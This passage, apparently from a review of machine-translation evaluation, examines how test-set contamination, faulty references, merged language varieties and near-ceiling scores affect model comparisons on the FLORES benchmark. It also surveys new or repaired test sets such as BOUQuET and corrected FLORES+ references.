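Tan and colleagues suggest testing for memorisation by replacing the names and numbers in the source. When they replaced all of them, BLOOMZ lost 10 to 20 BLEU points, but Llama, which was reportedly not trained on FLORES, also lost about 10. Even a correct translation loses points in this test, because the reference still contains the old names.

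In *Cultivar*, Chen, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem by changing the reference too. They chose 200 FLORES sentences and had GPT-5.5 adapt each one to a particular place, for example by replacing the people and towns in a German sentence with Swiss ones. Someone who had lived there then checked the new source and its English reference. The researchers made 27 such sets and had 32 open models translate them into English.

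Most models scored within about 2 BLEU points of their result on the original sentences, but Aya Expanse 8B fell by 8.9 points and Seed-X-PPO-7B, a translation model, by 9.7. Neither model often produced words that occurred only in the old references, so there is no direct evidence that they had memorised the text. A Chinese speaker checked some of the outputs from three Chinese sets and found 61 errors in Seed-X's translations and 54 in Qwen3.5-9B's, yet Seed-X scored 5 to 9 BLEU points higher on every set. Seed-X may have learned the style and sentence patterns of FLORES, which would help it match the references without making its translations more accurate.

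### Whether COMET is less affected

Nobody seems to have measured directly whether memorised references raise string metrics more than COMET, but simple arithmetic suggests that they should. Suppose a model's ordinary translations average 40 on BLEU, 62 on chrF and 87 on COMET-22, and it reproduces the reference for one sentence in ten. A reproduced reference scores 100 on BLEU and chrF and perhaps 97 on COMET-22, so the averages rise by about 6 points on BLEU, 4 on chrF and 1 on COMET-22. By the WMT25 thresholds, the BLEU and chrF increases are large enough to suggest an improvement that people would notice, but the COMET-22 increase is not.

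In the nearest experiment, Tan and colleagues trained Llama on FLORES translations between English and ten other languages until it had memorised many of them. They then tested it on all the pairs, including some it had not been trained on, such as French–Tamil. BLEU rose by up to 16 points in most of the new pairs. COMET-22 fell in every pair except those into Maori and Xhosa, where it was already very low. The researchers suspect that the model recited some sentences and translated the rest worse than before. If so, the recited sentences affected BLEU more than the worse translations did, while the worse translations had the larger effect on COMET-22. Only separate scores for the recited sentences would confirm this. The training was also heavier than an accidental leak is likely to be.

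Learned metrics are affected too. Kocyigit and colleagues also scored their models with MetricX, and labelled pairs improved all of those scores.

### Errors in the references

Native speakers have found many mistakes in FLORES+. In *Languages Still Left Behind* (Taguchi, Mai and colleagues, 2025), one speaker of each of four languages checked the first 50 development sentences. The score in the last column gives full credit for a correct sentence, two-thirds for a minor error, one-third for a major error and none for a critical error.

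| Language | Correct sentences | Sentences with critical errors | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 34 | 4 | 76 |
| Asante Twi | 27 | 0 | 70 |
| South Azerbaijani | 12 | 1 | 64 |
| Jinghpaw | 1 | 13 | 40 |

In one reference translation into Jinghpaw, a language spoken in northern Myanmar, an English sentence about police asking protesters to move back because of traffic became one about police telling people to organise the houses that are blocking the way. Some of the difficulty comes from the English texts, which mention things Jinghpaw has no settled word for, such as a pit stop in motor racing or spring as a season.

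The FLORES team required a score of 90 but never defined the formula. Taguchi and colleagues had to devise their own, so their results don't prove that these languages would have failed the original check. One annotator and 50 sentences is also a small sample, although it is hard to explain only one correct sentence out of 50 by the annotator's strictness.

Errors in the references affect some metrics more than others. Many South Azerbaijani references lack an invisible character that the standard spelling requires inside some words. Correcting the 50 sentences meant editing the equivalent of 64% of the words but only 16% of the characters. A system that spells correctly would therefore lose far more on BLEU than on chrF.

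Taguchi and colleagues also tested how much a system could score just by copying names. They built fake translations from the names in each English sentence and added the word "dummy" 50 times to avoid the penalty for short outputs. The average BLEU was 0.29. If that is on the usual 0 to 100 scale, like their other BLEU scores, it is close to zero, though they call it non-trivial. The padding also lowers precision, so the test is a poor measure of how much correctly copied names add to an otherwise normal translation.

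In their last experiment, which is more worrying, they trained a small NLLB model further on Jinghpaw folktales, dictionary examples and web text. For English to Jinghpaw, BLEU rose from 3.7 to 11.4 on other folktales and from 13.1 to 21.2 on textbook dialogues, but fell from 9.7 to 3.9 on FLORES. A developer who relied on FLORES would have rejected the new model. Some of the fall may reflect a real weakness, since folktales are poor preparation for news and travel guides, but the FLORES references are too bad to tell how much.

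### Language varieties

Some references are in the wrong variety of a language. *Correcting FLORES Evaluation Dataset for Four African Languages* (2024) lists online complaints from users that four of the Arabic dialect sets, including Moroccan, were almost the same as Standard Arabic, and that the Cantonese set contained Mandarin in traditional characters. Meta's method probably explains the Arabic complaint. According to *No Language Left Behind*, translators adapted the dialect sets from the Standard Arabic version, and reviewers checked only a list of terms for dialects thought to be close to it.

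A model asked to write such a dialect could therefore score well by writing Standard Arabic instead. Developers still use these sets. *Jais 3* (2026), a November report on an Arabic-centred model, uses FLORES+ to test translation in eight dialects.

The opposite problem occurs when one language code covers two written varieties. FLORES+ had a reference for Tsonga as written in South Africa, but none for Xichangana, the Mozambican variety, which has the same code. For *Measuring the Cost of Variety Conflation in Multilingual MT Evaluation*, Ali, Mateus and Mangue (2026) commissioned a Xichangana reference and scored translations from Portuguese against both references. NLLB and Google Translate produced one translation for the two varieties, while GPT-5.6 Sol and a version of NLLB with extra training produced a separate translation for each.

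| System | spBLEU, Tsonga reference | spBLEU, Xichangana reference |
|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | 22.4 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 21.4 | 7.5 |
| NLLB | 18.9 | 5.8 |
| NLLB with extra training | 17.5 | 12.9 |

The system that came last in Tsonga was clearly the best in Xichangana. Spelling accounts for some of the difference, because Xichangana has *sv* where Tsonga has *sw*, as in *sva* and *swa*. Ali and colleagues go too far in attributing the whole drop for NLLB and Google to the variety, because different people translated the two references, and the Xichangana one has about a fifth fewer words. Still, a Mozambican hospital would probably have chosen badly if it had relied on the Tsonga scores.

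### Scores near the ceiling

For widely spoken languages, the leading models have almost no room left to improve on FLORES. The next table gives results from *Hy-MT3* for one model from each of seven developers, with reasoning on. The FLORES-200 columns cover translation between English and 31 other languages, excluding Chinese.

| Model | FLORES-200, TransRubric | FLORES-200, GEMBA | WMT26, TransRubric | WMT26, GEMBA |
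|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 96.8 | 92.1 | 92.6 | 83.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 96.2 | 92.1 | 91.3 | 83.5 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 95.8 | 92.5 | 89.5 | 83.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 95.4 | 91.9 | 78.4 | 76.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95.2 | 91.8 | 89.5 | 81.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.1 | 93.2 | 89.2 | 81.3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 94.6 | 92.3 | 87.1 | 79.2 |

On FLORES, all seven models are within 2.2 points of each other on TransRubric and 1.4 on GEMBA. On WMT26, the ranges are 14.2 points on TransRubric and 7.5 on GEMBA, or 5.5 and 4.3 without GLM-5.3.

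With such small gaps on FLORES, the choice of metric decides the order. Claude is sixth on TransRubric and first on GEMBA. The rank correlation between the two orders is −0.21, so knowing one order is no help in guessing the other. On WMT26 it is 0.93. The same two LLM judges therefore largely agree when the test leaves room for differences. (Seven models is a small number, and two judges can agree and both be wrong.)

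Tencent's claim has the same problem. With reasoning off, its Hy-MT3-30B-A3B beats Qwen3.8-Max on TransRubric by 0.3 to 0.5 points in all three groups of FLORES directions, but trails it on GEMBA by 0.7 to 0.8 points in all three. One of TransRubric's two judges is a Qwen model, so bias towards a judge's own model family can't explain this result.

Faulty references may also limit the maximum score. Both judges had access to the FLORES references, and a judge that relies on a wrong reference will mark down a correct translation. Some of the last five points may be impossible to earn without repeating the reference's mistakes.

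FLORES still separates weaker systems. TransRubric scores for translation between English and 64 lower-resource languages range from 26.9 for Tencent's previous 1.8-billion-parameter model to 96.6 for DeepSeek.

### New tests and repairs

Using new texts every year, as WMT does, is the most direct way to avoid contamination. WMT publishes the texts after the competition, so they protect the test only while they are new. A WMT26 score is sure to be free of contamination only if the model's training data ended before those texts appeared. Difficulty sampling addresses saturation, but difficult texts can leak as easily as simple ones. Neither method helps with most of the world's languages, since WMT26 covers only 23 language pairs.

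Keeping part of a test secret works for longer. But the English originals of FLORES-101's private sentences came from the same public websites as the rest, so the references for translation into English were never really secret. Evaluators also have to share a secret test's source sentences when they test a commercial model. Judging by Kocyigit and colleagues' results, this does little harm as long as the references stay private.

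For *BOUQuET* (Andrews, Artetxe and colleagues, 2025), linguists wrote new sentences instead of reusing public ones. They wrote 250 in each of seven languages, including Hindi, Indonesian and Russian, and translated them into English. The sentences form paragraphs in eight kinds of text, from dialogues to instructions, with notes on context for later translators. Volunteers can translate from any of these languages, so a Guarani speaker can start from Spanish. The researchers planned to keep 522 development sentences hidden at first.

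The rest is public, so it can leak as FLORES did. Scores on BOUQuET may also reach their ceiling sooner, because its makers kept the sentences fairly easy so that volunteers could translate them. New texts also don't fix problems with the metrics. In the first trial, CometKiwi ranked GPT-4o first of three systems and MetricX ranked it last, although the two metrics had agreed on the order on an older test set. Andrews and colleagues suspect that the metrics work poorly on the wider range of styles.

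Many languages have no replacement for FLORES. In March 2026, Alastruey and colleagues counted 213 varieties in FLORES+. To test 1,561, they had to use the Bible, which covers a single subject and has been public for much longer than FLORES. Contamination and saturation are also smaller worries in languages that models barely know. In 2026, Ali and colleagues gave Sena, which has about two million speakers in Mozambique, its first FLORES+ reference. The better of the two systems they tested scored 12.6 on spBLEU.

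In such languages the references are the main concern, and people can correct them, as native speakers have done for the Hausa, Northern Sotho, Tsonga and Zulu sets. A paper then needs to state which version of FLORES+ it used. A developer can also rescore an older system's saved outputs against the corrected references, which takes almost no compute with chrF.
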